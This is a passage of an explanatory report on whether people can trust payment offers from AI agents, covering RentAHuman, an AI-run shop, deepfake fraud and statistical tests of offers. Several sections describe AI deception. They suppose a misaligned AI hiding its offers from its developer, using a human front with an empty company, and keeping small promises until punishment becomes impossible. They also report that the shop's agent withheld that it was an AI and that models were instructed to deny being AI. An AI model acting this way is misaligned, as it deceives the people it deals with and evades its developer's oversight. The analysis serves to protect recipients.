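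A party that makes the same promise privately to millions can't control what the recipients do with their messages. Suppose each recipient has a one-in-a-million chance of publishing the conversation. With 1,000 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 0.1%. With ten million, it is 99.995%, and the party should expect about ten leaks. Two published conversations would be enough to show that it had offered different terms or stated different motives.

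If the promisor fails to pay one recipient, that person can publish the offer, proof that they finished the work, and evidence that no payment arrived. Other recipients may see this even if the promisor kept them apart. Those who think the same system, or another copy of it, wrote to them will reasonably doubt their own offers. The promisor can limit this damage by using a different name with each recipient, but then it can't build a reputation by paying any of them.

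Leaks protect recipients only if people believe the leaks are real. Anyone can invent a transcript, including a developer that wants to discredit the AI's offers or an AI that wants to advertise its generosity. An honest promisor could avoid much of this problem by publicly offering everyone the same terms. But a misaligned AI that did this would alert its developer, so it would have a reason to keep its offers private even if it meant to honour them.

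## What has happened when AI agents have hired people?

AI agents have offered strangers money for work, mostly in public and for small sums. In the cases that journalists and researchers have examined closely, a person or company usually backed the agent, and the worker's chance of getting paid depended mainly on that backer.

The best-known website where AI agents hire people is RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026. Agents can post paid tasks there and choose among the applicants. Semafor reported that an agent helping to run a convention paid someone to bring more beer when the supply was running low.

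RentAHuman holds payments in escrow. According to the site's own description, *Hire humans for any task*, the worker sends proof of the finished task, and the hirer reviews it and then releases the money. Because the hirer judges the work, one that doesn't want to pay can reject the proof.

### Who posted the jobs

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers the 303 listings that were publicly visible on the site on 20 February. Of these, 99 (32.7%) had come through channels meant for software rather than the ordinary web pages. This doesn't prove that an AI decided to post them, because a person can use the same channels. But one account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart, which is hard to do by hand.

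Workers had no reliable way to tell these jobs from the others. The site's data labelled 300 of the 303 listings as posted by a human, including all 99 that came through the software channels. The account with 20 jobs used three display names, "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor". If it had cheated a worker under one name, a warning about that name would not have helped people who dealt with the account under the other two.

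By May, the labels were somewhat more varied. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) studied 779 task listings, all but one from RentAHuman. Of these, 676 were labeled as posted by humans, 72 by agents or bots, and 31 by "other". The 72 came from only 20 display names. Users or the platform choose the labels, and outsiders can't verify them.

*Hire a human*, an El País article by Pérez Colomé (2026), reports that the site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, has since confirmed that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings. The article describes someone who stood in a square in Budapest for two hours that October, for $70, with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job", but an artist named Peter Weiler had thought of the job and offered the money to try out the site. Another listing offered €9 for someone to walk slowly in circles outside Porto's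 city hall for ten minutes and film it. Somebody did it, though the listing gave no reason for the task.

### What the workers had to reveal

YeckehZaare mainly studied what hirers wanted as proof. About 31% of the listings required evidence of the worker's identity, 24% required the use of a personal account, and 37% required a photograph. Workers therefore often had to identify themselves to a hirer whose own identity they could not check.

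The advertised price leaves out the risk of sending personal documents. The median job in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample paid $25. Suppose the work takes time worth $15 to the worker, and sending a copy of a passport carries a 1% chance of a $2,000 loss. The expected cost is then $35, so the job isn't worth taking even if the worker is certain to get the $25.

Listings with an agent or bot label differed from the others in some of their requirements.

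| Requirement | Agent or bot label | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| Action in the physical world | 75% | 45% |
| Photograph | 57% | 35% |
| Repeated work or checks | 39% | 17% |
| Proof of location | 3% | 12% |

It would make sense for software to hire people mainly for physical tasks, but a few posters can easily distort the figures for 72 listings. Some display names had both agent-labelled and human-labelled listings. When YeckehZaare removed the one with the most agent-labelled listings, the share of agent-labelled listings requiring repeated work or checks fell to 8%, below the share for humans.

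### Work done and no money received

One of the two researchers behind the February study applied for a job that offered money for following an Instagram page, then followed the page and sent a screenshot. The hirer never accepted the application or paid the researcher.

Escrow didn't help, because it protects a worker only once the hirer has accepted them. Some listings offered $1 each to as many as 500 people for a similar task. If 500 applicants follow the account to show that they are serious, the hirer gets the followers and can keep the $500 by accepting none of them.

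Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that hirers exploit this gap systematically. Of the 37 listings marked "completed", 35 had no worker recorded as hired. One unpaid test can't support such a broad conclusion, since hirers can also close a listing by hand after changing their minds or finding someone elsewhere. Still, a "completed" listing was no evidence that anyone had earned anything. The study also found some plainly abusive jobs, such as creating fake accounts.

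Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered his services on the site and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He first asked for $20 an hour and then for $5, but no agent contacted him, according to Wilkins's *Man Lets AI Rent His Body*. Rogers then applied for a $10 job to listen to a podcast and tweet about it, and never heard back.

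An agent called Adi did accept Rogers almost immediately, to deliver flowers to the AI company Anthropic for $110. He realised that the delivery was a publicity stunt for an AI start-up and stopped replying. Adi sent him ten messages within a day and then wrote to his work email. For a third job, putting up flyers for 50 cents each, Rogers took a taxi to the pickup point. His contact changed the meeting place during the ride, and the flyers weren't ready when he arrived.

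None of these was a clear default. Rogers turned down the best-paid job, and he never got to put up the flyers. He lost time and a taxi fare before anyone owed him a wage.

A dispute in March 2026 came closer to a broken promise. An agent called Lobsty Klawfman chose Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez, a content creator in Mexico, to return a lobster to the sea for $270. Alvarez posted photographs and then underwater film of the lobster. The agent wrote that the money had left escrow, but Alvarez complained of working two days without pay. Wilkins could not establish whether the money ever arrived (*Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a…*).

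The agent's human handlers, who stayed anonymous, said they had sent the payment but that something might have gone wrong, because RentAHuman "barely works for human users". Both sides could have been telling the truth if the money left escrow and got stuck on the way. A worker can't easily tell whether the hirer, the site or a payment company is at fault, and each can blame the others.

The handlers also helped judge the work, and were in effect the agent's oracle. The agent couldn't see photographs or video, so they told it that Alvarez's film left out the moment of release, and it scolded him for this. Although the agent made the promise, Alvarez depended on the honesty of people whose names he may not have known.

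### How much hiring took place

When Mehta and Deshkumar collected their data, RentAHuman's homepage advertised 12,049 "total bounties". The 303 listings had exactly 12,049 places in total, so the site had almost certainly counted places rather than listings. A listing with places for 500 people to follow an account would have counted as 500 bounties. Semafor's figure of more than 11,000 job ads may have come from the same count.

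On *RentAHuman*, a page hosted by the start-up investor Y Combinator, Liteplo claims that the site reached 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks. Neither figure shows that anyone got a job. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) reports that an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit suggested almost nobody had. Christopher Helm, a business informatics researcher, had found that anyone could read RentAHuman's internal data without a password. In February he downloaded 500,000 profiles. More than 400,000 were duplicates, and every profile showed zero bookings.

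Helm also contacted hundreds of users. Some had paid $10 a month for a "verification" that would supposedly show them to agents more often, but none had received a job. At that price, 2,000 subscribers would bring in $20,000 a month, so the revenue could have come from people looking for work rather than from anyone hiring them.

This account is second-hand, and Artificial Studio advertises its own AI tools at the end of the article. The zeros may also leave out some jobs, because the site handled direct bookings separately from listings that workers apply to. Still, Mehta and Deshkumar's data point to very little paid work, since only two of the completed listings had a worker recorded as hired.

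Even workers' own statements could mislead. Three people had said publicly that an AI agent called Memeothy hired them. They told Die Zeit that they had approached Memeothy themselves and dealt with it through private messages on X, not through RentAHuman. Memeothy's replies to the newspaper took more than a week, which suggests a human was involved.

The jobs in Budapest and Porto show that people were completing tasks by October, but the market was still small. Hirers had already cancelled 404 of the 779 listings from May. Of two rival sites that YeckehZaare checked, one had a single listing in May and the other had none. In August, the first had no open listings and the second had four. Because there are so few jobs and hirers can change their names, a worker will rarely find anyone who can say whether a particular agent pays.

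### A shop with an AI manager

The workers at Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, had a much better reason to expect to be paid. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, signed a three-year lease and put an agent called Luna in charge. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as effectively the shop's chief executive. Luna had a corporate card, a phone and an email address. It advertised on large job sites, held short phone interviews and hired two full-time employees, according to Particle.news's *AI Agent Runs San Francisco Store as Autonomous Boss*.

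Andon Labs legally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*. At the launch, the company added "For now" to its statement that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone."

That guarantee was valuable because the shop could hardly have paid two full-time wages from its own sales. In its early days, it had spent about $15,000 on stock and sold about $2,000 worth of goods. If the employees had relied on Luna alone, they might have gone unpaid even if Luna was honest.

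An AI agent can also fail to pay by mistake. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes how Mona, an agent at a café opened by Andon Labs, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Another of the company's agents, Vendo, took orders from about 25 journalists at Fortune. It lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made, then ordered everything the night before the event. A similar false record of wages would show a payment that the worker never received. An agent that made promises to millions of people would have to be far more reliable than Vendo.

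A wage guarantee also doesn't protect the job. In August, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude had fired an employee while managing staff at a San Francisco store.

### What Luna told applicants

Luna told applicants it was an AI when they asked, but did not always say so at the start of a call. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' own account, Luna kept quiet when it judged that telling applicants would make them less likely to take the job.

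This probably made little difference to whether the employees got their wages, because Andon Labs owed the money either way. It would matter more for a promise that depended on the manager's later decisions, such as "I'll give you more hours in the summer". An applicant who thought the manager was human might not consider, for example, that Andon Labs could replace Luna with a different model before the summer.

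Luna evidently expected people to trust an AI employer less, or at least to find one less attractive. The hiring cases can't show whether it was right, because most people on RentAHuman could not tell which offers came from an AI, and at Andon Market a company guaranteed the pay. A proper test would make everyone the same offer with the same backing, but tell some people that it came from a person and others that it came from an AI. The study of robots selling cars doesn't settle the question either, because it measured suspicion of a cheap sale rather than belief in a later payment.

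### Borrowed credibility

Luna's offer of a job was believable because another party would have to honour it. A company, a platform or an individual can make an AI's offer believable in this way by backing it. The recipient then needs to trust the backer and to be right that the backer stands behind the offer.

Suppose the sender of the $1,000 email says it works for a well-known company. The recipient is 95% sure the company would pay if it had made the offer, but thinks there is only a 15% chance the sender is telling the truth. If an impostor would never pay, the chance of payment is about 14%, which is below the 20% the recipient needs. The company's excellent reputation hardly helps, because almost all of the recipient's doubt is about whether the sender works there.

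Backers also differ in how much responsibility they accept. Andon Labs took full responsibility for paying. RentAHuman offers to hold the money, but that doesn't help applicants the hirer never accepts. Lobsty Klawfman's handlers vouched for the agent but didn't give their names, so they had little reputation to lose if Alvarez went unpaid.

Most offers on RentAHuman probably did have a person's money behind them. Hirers priced 290 of the 303 listings from February in dollars or euros and the other 13 in cryptocurrency. A lawyer who checked the site's payment page found that it used ordinary cards and bank transfers. An agent that pays this way needs access to a person's or company's account, but it may not have the owner's permission, and the worker may never learn who the owner is.

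### Whom an unpaid worker can sue

An AI agent is not a legal person, so an unpaid worker has to find somebody else to sue. In the JURIST commentary *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, the same lawyer, who practises in Iran, writes that the other party to the contract might be the agent's developer, the owner of the account it used, or the platform. The lawyer considers the question unsettled and complains that RentAHuman avoids it by saying that agents "hire" workers.

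Workers at Andon Market have a named employer, so they know whom to bring a claim against. Someone in Alvarez's position would first have to find out who the anonymous handlers were, and might then have to bring a claim in another country. For the median job, which pays $25, almost any lawsuit would cost more than the wage.

The problem is harder if no human meant to make the offer. Mehta and Deshkumar found seven jobs posted under the names "Cursor Agent" and "User", apparently by an AI assistant in a code editor. They think the software developer using the assistant may not have known about the posts. The developer could then deny having agreed to pay anyone, and the worker could reply that the developer had given the assistant access to the site. JURIST's commentator sees a similar difficulty in criminal and civil liability, because an agent with a broad goal may give instructions that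 its user neither wrote nor foresaw.

Employment law might help some workers. A hirer that dictates exactly how to do a task looks more like an employer than a customer, and the commentator thinks software tends to do this. In 2021, the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber drivers were entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber controlled their work closely. An appeals court in Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers. Workers who do have such rights can enforce them only against an employer they can identify.

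Workers may also face legal risks they can't see. The commentator imagines an agent that wants to track someone's movements. It pays one person to note when a certain man leaves a building, another to photograph a house and a third to check which car is parked outside. Each errand looks harmless, and none of the three learns what the others are doing. A worker who considered only the pay and the time would underestimate what they could lose by accepting.

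Some recipients can't be paid even by an honest hirer. When the commentator signed up from Iran, RentAHuman said its paid tasks were not available there. A promisor that wants to pay people worldwide through ordinary banks will meet similar obstacles.

### A human front for a misaligned AI

A misaligned AI acting against its developer could not openly rely on the developer's credibility, though it could pretend to speak for the company. It could also recruit one person as a front to register a business, open a bank account and sign contracts. Recipients would then deal with a business they could sue, and might never learn that an AI was involved. The AI would have to convince only the front, not every recipient, that it would pay.

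But the front would take on a large risk. If they sign contracts promising $1,000 each to 1,000 workers and the AI then stops sending money, their business owes $1 million. A cautious front would want the full sum before signing, but could then disappear with it, and the AI could not go to court to get it back.

The front could reduce their risk by signing through a company that owns almost nothing. If the AI stopped paying, the company would go bankrupt and the front might lose very little. The workers would have a real contract and a company to sue, but no money to collect.

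## How can recipients test an offer, and which tests are cheap to fake?

A test of an offer is useful to the extent that honest promisors pass it more often than cheats do. Seeing a contract with a registered company, for example, should barely change a recipient's mind if a cheat can set up an empty company as easily as an honest sender can set up a real one.

Suppose 1 in 50 offers like the $1,000 email is honest. Of 1,000 such offers, 20 are honest and 980 come from cheats. If 95% of honest senders and 60% of cheats pass a test, 19 honest senders and 588 cheats pass. Passing the test therefore raises the probability that a sender is honest from 2% to 19 in 607, or about 3%. If only 2% of cheats can pass, about 20 cheats pass along with the 19 honest senders, and the probability rises to about 49%.

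This is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds after passing = odds before × (honest pass rate ÷ cheat pass rate).

The odds that the sender is honest start at 1 to 49. Passing the easy test multiplies them by 1.6, and passing the hard one multiplies them by 47.5. The $200 task is worth doing only if the chance of payment is at least 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If honest senders always pay and cheats never do, a single test has to multiply the odds by just over 12 to reach that level. If 95% of honest senders pass the test, this means that no more than about 8% of cheats can pass it.

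Recipients learn more from an easy test when the sender fails it than when the sender passes. One honest sender and 392 cheats would fail the easy test above, so a failure lowers the estimated chance that the sender is honest from 2% to about 0.25%.

Passing many easy tests may not help much. If the results were unrelated, passing ten tests would raise the estimated chance that the sender is honest from 2% to 67%. But a cheat with software that fakes a face can probably fake a voice and a passport too. If the senders who pass one test also pass the other nine, ten passes raise the estimate only to 3%, the same as one pass would.

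A pass is also weaker evidence when the sender picks the test. Suppose there are nine hard tests, each of which 2% of cheats can pass, and the sender chooses which one to take. If a cheat's chances on the different tests are unrelated, about 17% of cheats can pass at least one. Nearly every honest sender can too, so a pass raises the estimated chance that the sender is honest to only about 11%, instead of 49%. Recipients should be wary of proof the sender chose to offer, and ask for something else.

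### How many offers are honest?

The same test result means very different things depending on the base rate.

| Share of offers that are honest | After a test that 60% of cheats pass | After a test that 2% of cheats pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15% | 84% |
| 1 in 50 | 3% | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 5% |

Nobody knows what share of unsolicited offers of money are fraudulent, because official figures leave out honest offers and most frauds. The FTC's testimony to the US Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), lists 3 million fraud reports for 2025. It also cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Americans reported losing just over $12 billion to fraud in 2024, but the agency estimates that the total, including unreported losses, could be as high as $195.9 billion.

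IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, reports that victims lost $503 million in 2025 to "non-payment/non-delivery", the FBI category closest to a broken promise. That total doesn't show how many similar promises people kept. The 1 in 50 figure is an assumption, and it may be generous for an anonymous offer of $1,000.

The base rate also differs between recipients. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, describes mail scammers' own records, in which 62% of victims had paid more than once and the average was nine frauds per person. Scammers may well write more often to people who have paid before, so a past victim should probably start from a lower base rate than other recipients.

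A believable story may be weak evidence that an offer is genuine, because scammers who tell absurd stories might be doing so on purpose. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) explains why they might. In a collection of scam emails about hidden fortunes, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named some other West African country. Sending such an email costs almost nothing, but each reply leads to a long correspondence. The scammer loses money on anyone who replies and realises a week later that it is a scam. A ridiculous story puts off these people at the start and leaves mostly those likely to pay.

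In Herley's model, a conversation that fails costs the scammer *C*, and one that succeeds earns a net gain of *G*. Talking to everyone who might reply is profitable only if the share who will eventually pay is more than

*C*/(*G* + *C*).

If a scammer gains $2,000 (*G*) from each person who pays and loses $20 (*C*) on each conversation with someone who doesn't, more than 1 person in 101 has to pay for the scam to make a profit. If software cuts the cost of a conversation to 2 cents, just over 1 in 100,001 is enough. The scammer then has little reason to put doubters off and can tell everyone a sensible story. As conversations get cheaper, recipients should be less reassured by an offer that sounds reasonable.

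Herley's explanation may be wrong about Nigeria. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had no data on which emails succeed. Perhaps most "Nigerian" emails come from beginners who copy an old format and earn little. But scammers do screen people. Insiders interviewed for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* said workers in scam compounds drop targets who reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. Asking a lot of questions may therefore get rid of a human scammer, but not a program that can answer them all for a few cents.

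### Faces, voices and good conversation

A video call is a weaker test than it used to be because fraudsters can now fake faces with deepfakes, which are realistic imitations generated by AI. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a phishing message. According to Fortune (2024), the employee was suspicious at first, but then joined a video call with what appeared to be Arup's chief financial officer and other colleagues. They were deepfakes, and the employee sent the fraudsters HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) in 15 transfers. Hong Kong police said they had never before seen a fake video conference in such a scheme, the South China Morning Post reported.

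The same fraudsters had faked the faces of all the colleagues on the call, so seeing them amounted to one test, though it must have felt like several separate confirmations. The employee discovered the fraud by checking with the company through a channel the fraudsters did not control. Checking this way before the first transfer could have saved all the money.

Experiments show that people are poor at telling real from fake by looking and listening. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, had 1,768 people judge recordings in an online game. The players accepted 64.1% of the real voices and 38.7% of the fakes made with commercial tools. So if 1 caller in 50 is real and the rest use such tools, a listener's estimate that a caller is real should rise from 2% to about 3% if the voice sounds real, and fall to about 1% if it sounds fake. Players were no better at catching fakes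 than those in a similar 2021 study, but they accepted fewer real voices (the earlier figure was 72.7%), so an honest caller is now more likely to fail this test.

A copy of a familiar voice is even harder to notice. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, played people pairs of recordings. When one was a real speaker and the other a clone of that speaker, listeners said they were the same person about 80% of the time. The company whose software made the clones sells instant cloning for as little as $5 a month.

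*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviewed nine studies and found that untrained people often do little better than guessing when they judge high-quality fake faces in still pictures. People did better with video in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), recognising 79% of real videos and 72% of deepfakes. At those rates, if a video has a 2% chance of being real, a viewer's judgement that it is real raises that chance to about 5%. But the viewers were as confident about the deepfakes as about the real videos, so they couldn't tell when they were likely to be wrong.

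These fakes already appear in ordinary fraud. From mid-2024 on, researchers interviewed 34 scam-compound insiders about AI, and all of them said they used it in their daily work. Brief "verification" calls with a swapped face were routine. The FBI's report for 2025 was its first to count scams that involve AI. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives the totals as 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, about $40,000 per complaint. Victims who never realised that a face or voice was fake would be missing from that count.

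If the promisor is an AI, a video call can count against it, because an honest AI has no human face to show. Suppose 5% of honest AI senders would appear as a person on a call, while 60% of cheats would. A recipient who sees a human face should then lower their estimate that the sender is honest from 2% to about 0.2%.

People also judge an offer by how well the sender answers their questions, which is a poor test when the sender may be an AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several groups of people, including elite debaters, four of them world champions. In text conversations about British policy, the systems shifted opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did, even though the debaters had picked the topics and prepared for about eight hours. In another experiment, AI raised more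 than three times as much money for a charity as professional canvassers did.

Much of the AI's advantage came from the amount of information it gave. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A recipient might therefore gain some protection by insisting on short answers and taking a day to think about them. But no one has tested this with offers of money, and an AI that only matches a champion debater is still very persuasive.

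A small trial in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* more closely resembled a scam. For a week, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners, not knowing that one was an AI. Both partners followed a scam playbook and finally asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI got 46% to install it, and the humans got 18%. The human partners were university staff with six hours' training, so experienced scammers might have done better, and the two partners recommended different apps. The AI used commercial models that normally say they are AI, but one line of instructions made them deny it, so asking "Are you an AI?" is one of the easiest tests to fake.

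### Nine tests

The table lists nine tests a recipient might ask for. The costs are rough estimates, and a sender that writes to many people can spread a fixed cost over all of them.

| Test | What a pass shows | What it costs to fake | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video call | The sender can produce a moving face and a voice | A few dollars a month for a voice, plus face-swapping software | A deepfake or a hired actor |
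| Testimonials | Someone wrote praise | Almost nothing | Invented people, or a few real ones whom the sender chose to pay |
| Verification badge | The account met the platform's conditions | A small fee, or the price of someone else's account | A bought or stolen account, or a badge that checks very little |
| Screenshot of a balance | The sender has an image | A few minutes of editing | Any image editor |
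| Signature from a funded account | The sender controls, or can get help from, whoever holds the key | Access to real money for a short time | Borrowed or stolen money, hidden debts, a later withdrawal |
| Small trial payment | The sender had that sum and expects something worth more | The payment itself | A cheat that is after something larger |
| Named company in a public register | The company exists | Nothing to borrow a name, a modest fee to register one | An impostor, or a company with no assets |
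| Licensed escrow holder the recipient chose | The full reward is out of the sender's hands | The full reward, at least until the deal ends | A false dispute, vague terms, frozen funds |
| Bond beyond the promisor's reach | The promisor will lose something if it defaults | The bond | A bond smaller than the gain from defaulting, or no reliable judge of default |

Testimonials are especially weak evidence because a sender can pay a few people what it promised and refer the recipient to them. They will honestly say that they got their money. Cheats with no real customers can invent some. Scam-compound workers told the interviewers that they bought other people's identities, often for $70 to $100 each, to set up social media profiles. A replica of an investment website, with its source code, cost a little over $200.

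At these prices, a badge or a professional-looking site can also prove little. Some badges confirm only that the holder paid, like the $10-a-month "verification" that RentAHuman sold to people looking for work.

A signature is much harder to fake than a screenshot. The owner of a blockchain account uses its secret key to sign a message, and anyone can check the result against the account's public address. The recipient should choose a new sentence for the sender to sign that includes the date, the recipient's name and the amount of the offer. Otherwise the sender could copy a signature that the account's real owner made for another purpose. A valid signature doesn't show how much the sender owes other people or whether the money will still be there tomorrow.

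A public register can show that a company exists, but not that the sender works for it. The FTC says nearly one in three fraud reports in 2025 concerned impostors, and people reported losing almost $1 billion to those posing as businesses. A recipient should therefore find the company's phone number independently and call to ask about the offer. Fraudsters also impersonate the authorities. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, describes a scheme in which they posed as staff of the FBI's internet crime centre and offered to recover victims' lost money.

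Escrow and bonds can protect a recipient even from a dishonest sender. But the recipient has to find the holder independently, since a link from the sender may lead to a fake page.

### Small promises kept and a large one broken

The hardest promisor to test is one that keeps every small promise and breaks the one that matters. It passes the early tests because, like an honest promisor, it benefits from keeping its word at that stage.

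Suppose a promisor has paid fifty debts of $20 on time. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance that a run of successes will continue, gives a 51 in 52 (98%) chance that the promisor will pay the next one on time. That may be a good estimate if the next debt is also $20. But the formula no longer applies if the next debt is $10,000, because the promisor then has a much better reason to default.

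In a hypothetical group of 100 promisors, two always pay and the other 98 are cheats. Of the cheats, 58 default on any debt, 30 pay only debts of up to $100, and 10 pay only debts of up to $2,000.

| What the recipient has seen | Promisors that would do this | Share that always pay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 2% |
| Fifty debts of $20 paid | 42 | 5% |
| One debt of $1,000 paid | 12 | 17% |

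The fifty small payments also add up to $1,000, but they reveal much less than the single large one. Neither is enough if the recipient is really concerned about a promise of $10,000, because ten of the twelve promisors that paid $1,000 would default on it.

The size of a payment can also be misleading. A payment tests a promisor only as much as the promisor is tempted to default, and that temptation is the money it would save minus whatever it would lose by getting caught. A promisor that pays a $1,000 debt while hoping for $1 million worth of help next month is giving up $1,000 to protect a much larger gain, so the payment doesn't show that it would pay if it needed nothing more.

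A recipient could try to make cheating look safe, for example by seeming to forget that the promisor owes them $50. Paying anyway looks honest, but a patient cheat might also pay. Suppose it expects to gain $1 million later if its reputation survives, and thinks there is a 1% chance that the recipient is testing it. Keeping the $50 would then cost it $10,000 on average. A cheat that expects to gain more from its final betrayal will behave more carefully until then.

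Tests can also assess the wrong party. In the scam compounds, the workers who win a victim's trust are not the ones who carry out the final theft. A victim who correctly judged that a worker was reluctant to hurt them would still lose their savings. Testing an AI has the same problem if a later version or another copy will decide whether to pay.

These difficulties are worst for a promise that falls due after a change in power. In the condition from the discussion of protection, *m* ≤ *h* + *r*, a promise kept today shows only that the value the promisor places on its word (*h*) plus the punishment for breaking it (*r*) is at least as great as what the promisor gives up by keeping it (*m*). The recipient needs to know whether the promisor will still keep its word once *r* has fallen to zero. No test before the change can show this, because an AI that values its word and an AI that is waiting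 until nobody can punish it both have reason to keep their promises until then. If 95% of each kind pass a test, a pass doesn't change the odds that the AI is one kind rather than the other.

Early tests can expose careless or impatient cheaters. They are least effective against a capable AI with a long-term plan, because it can work out which tests it needs to pass.

### Tests that need many people

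Recipients can run some tests as a group that none of them could run alone. The simplest is to compare offers. Suppose a sender has written to 3% of a country's population. If the sender picked people at random, someone who asks 50 acquaintances has a 78% chance of finding at least one other recipient. If only one recipient in ten will admit to having had an offer, the chance falls to 14%. Recipients who agree to keep the offer secret can't make this comparison, which is one of the easiest checks available. An honest AI might also want secrecy, so a request for it doesn't prove fraud.

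A group can also check whether debts already due were paid by sampling workers at random. The promisor described earlier, which paid only the 1,000 of its 100,000 workers with the largest online followings, would have excellent testimonials, but a randomly chosen worker would have a 99% chance of being unpaid. Detecting a smaller fraud takes a larger sample. If the promisor had cheated 5% of its workers, a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The sample doesn't have to grow with the number of workers, so 60 would be enough even for ten million.

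A fair sample is hard to get because the promisor may be the only one that knows who all the workers are, and it could leave out people it cheated or add accounts of its own. A group that keeps its own list could finalize it and then use the next public lottery draw to determine whom to ask, so that neither side can pick the names.

The same kind of draw could select people to demand payment early. Suppose a promisor owes 100,000 people $10,000 each for finished work, $1 billion in all, due in ten years. The group asks it to pay a random 1% of them now. A promisor with no money would fail this test. But a cheat that expects the other 99% to keep helping might pay the $10 million to reassure them, because it would still hope to keep the remaining $990 million.

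Larger and repeated draws are harder to exploit. If the promisor has to pay another 10,000 people every month, it will have paid everyone within ten months, leaving few debts to default on after a change in power. The random draw stops it from paying only the most influential people, and the early dates make it pay while it still needs help. The group can enforce this only by refusing further work, so its members must be willing to stop together.

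An honest promisor might fail this test. If it expects to get the $1 billion only by winning a struggle, it can't pay anybody now. Neither can a cheat in the same position, so the test doesn't distinguish between them. If the promise is protection after the struggle, recipients can't ask for it early.

A public register of defaults would help people who can't organise a group. Its main weakness is that cheated recipients often don't report. If 4.8% of them did, the rate in the research that the FTC cites, a promisor that had defaulted on 20 people would still have a 37% chance of a clean record. After 100 defaults, the chance would be below 1%. Recipients who had broken the law or their employment contract would probably report even less often.

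A cheat could also start again under a new name. To prevent this, recipients could require a promisor to sign every offer with the same secret key, and treat an unfamiliar key as having no record. The promisor could stay anonymous, but it would lose its good record whenever it changed keys. The register would also need evidence for each complaint, such as the signed offer and proof of the finished work, because rivals could otherwise fill it with false complaints.

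Groups can also make cheating less profitable. Herley suggests exposing scammers to more people who reply at length but never pay, the kind scammers try to avoid. In one of the paper's examples, cutting the share of likely victims by a factor of ten cuts the number the scammer can profitably find by a factor of about a thousand. This works because each conversation takes effort, so it would hardly affect an AI that can talk to everyone at once with almost none.

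### Do warnings reduce losses?

The best evidence that warnings work comes from a trial with people who had recently sent money to mail scammers. American postal inspectors intercept envelopes addressed to known fraudsters and return them to the senders. In *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign*, Langton and DeLiema (2025) used the return addresses to assign households at random. Some received a series of varied mailings about recognising and reporting scams, while others got their envelope back with no explanation. The inspectors then monitored the mail for four months to see who sent money again.

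*Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mailings cut repeat victimisation by five percentage points among 2,253 participants. The earlier summary gives this as a 22% lower risk, which implies that roughly 23% of households paid again without the mailings and about 18% with them. Most of the people who would have paid again therefore still did. The trial measured real payments, which few other studies do.

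Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud*, found that brief online lessons made Americans less likely to fall for fraudulent investments, and that with a reminder the effect lasted at least three months more. The lessons did not make people less willing to invest in general, which is encouraging for an honest stranger, because people who refused everything would refuse good offers too. However, the benefit was concentrated among financially sophisticated people, and the choices were hypothetical.

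A single mass message seems to do much less. In September 2020, a Danish bank warned its customers over 40 about criminals who phone people and pretend to be from a bank, the police or the tax office. Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda (2024), in *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?*, compared 247 fraud victims with 1,200 other customers and found no significant effect. Customers may not have read the message, or may have forgotten it by the time a criminal called. One of the bank's fraud experts also thought it was odd for a bank to tell people not to trust callers from banks.

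Jensen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which volunteers phoned 895 past fraud victims and either warned them about one type of scam, warned them about another, or just asked about television. Two or four weeks later, the researchers tried a mock scam on them. Both warnings helped. The warning about the same scam made more people refuse outright, but its effect seemed to fade, while the warning about a different scam kept working. So people who have learned to spot ordinary frauds may be somewhat better prepared for an offer from an AI.

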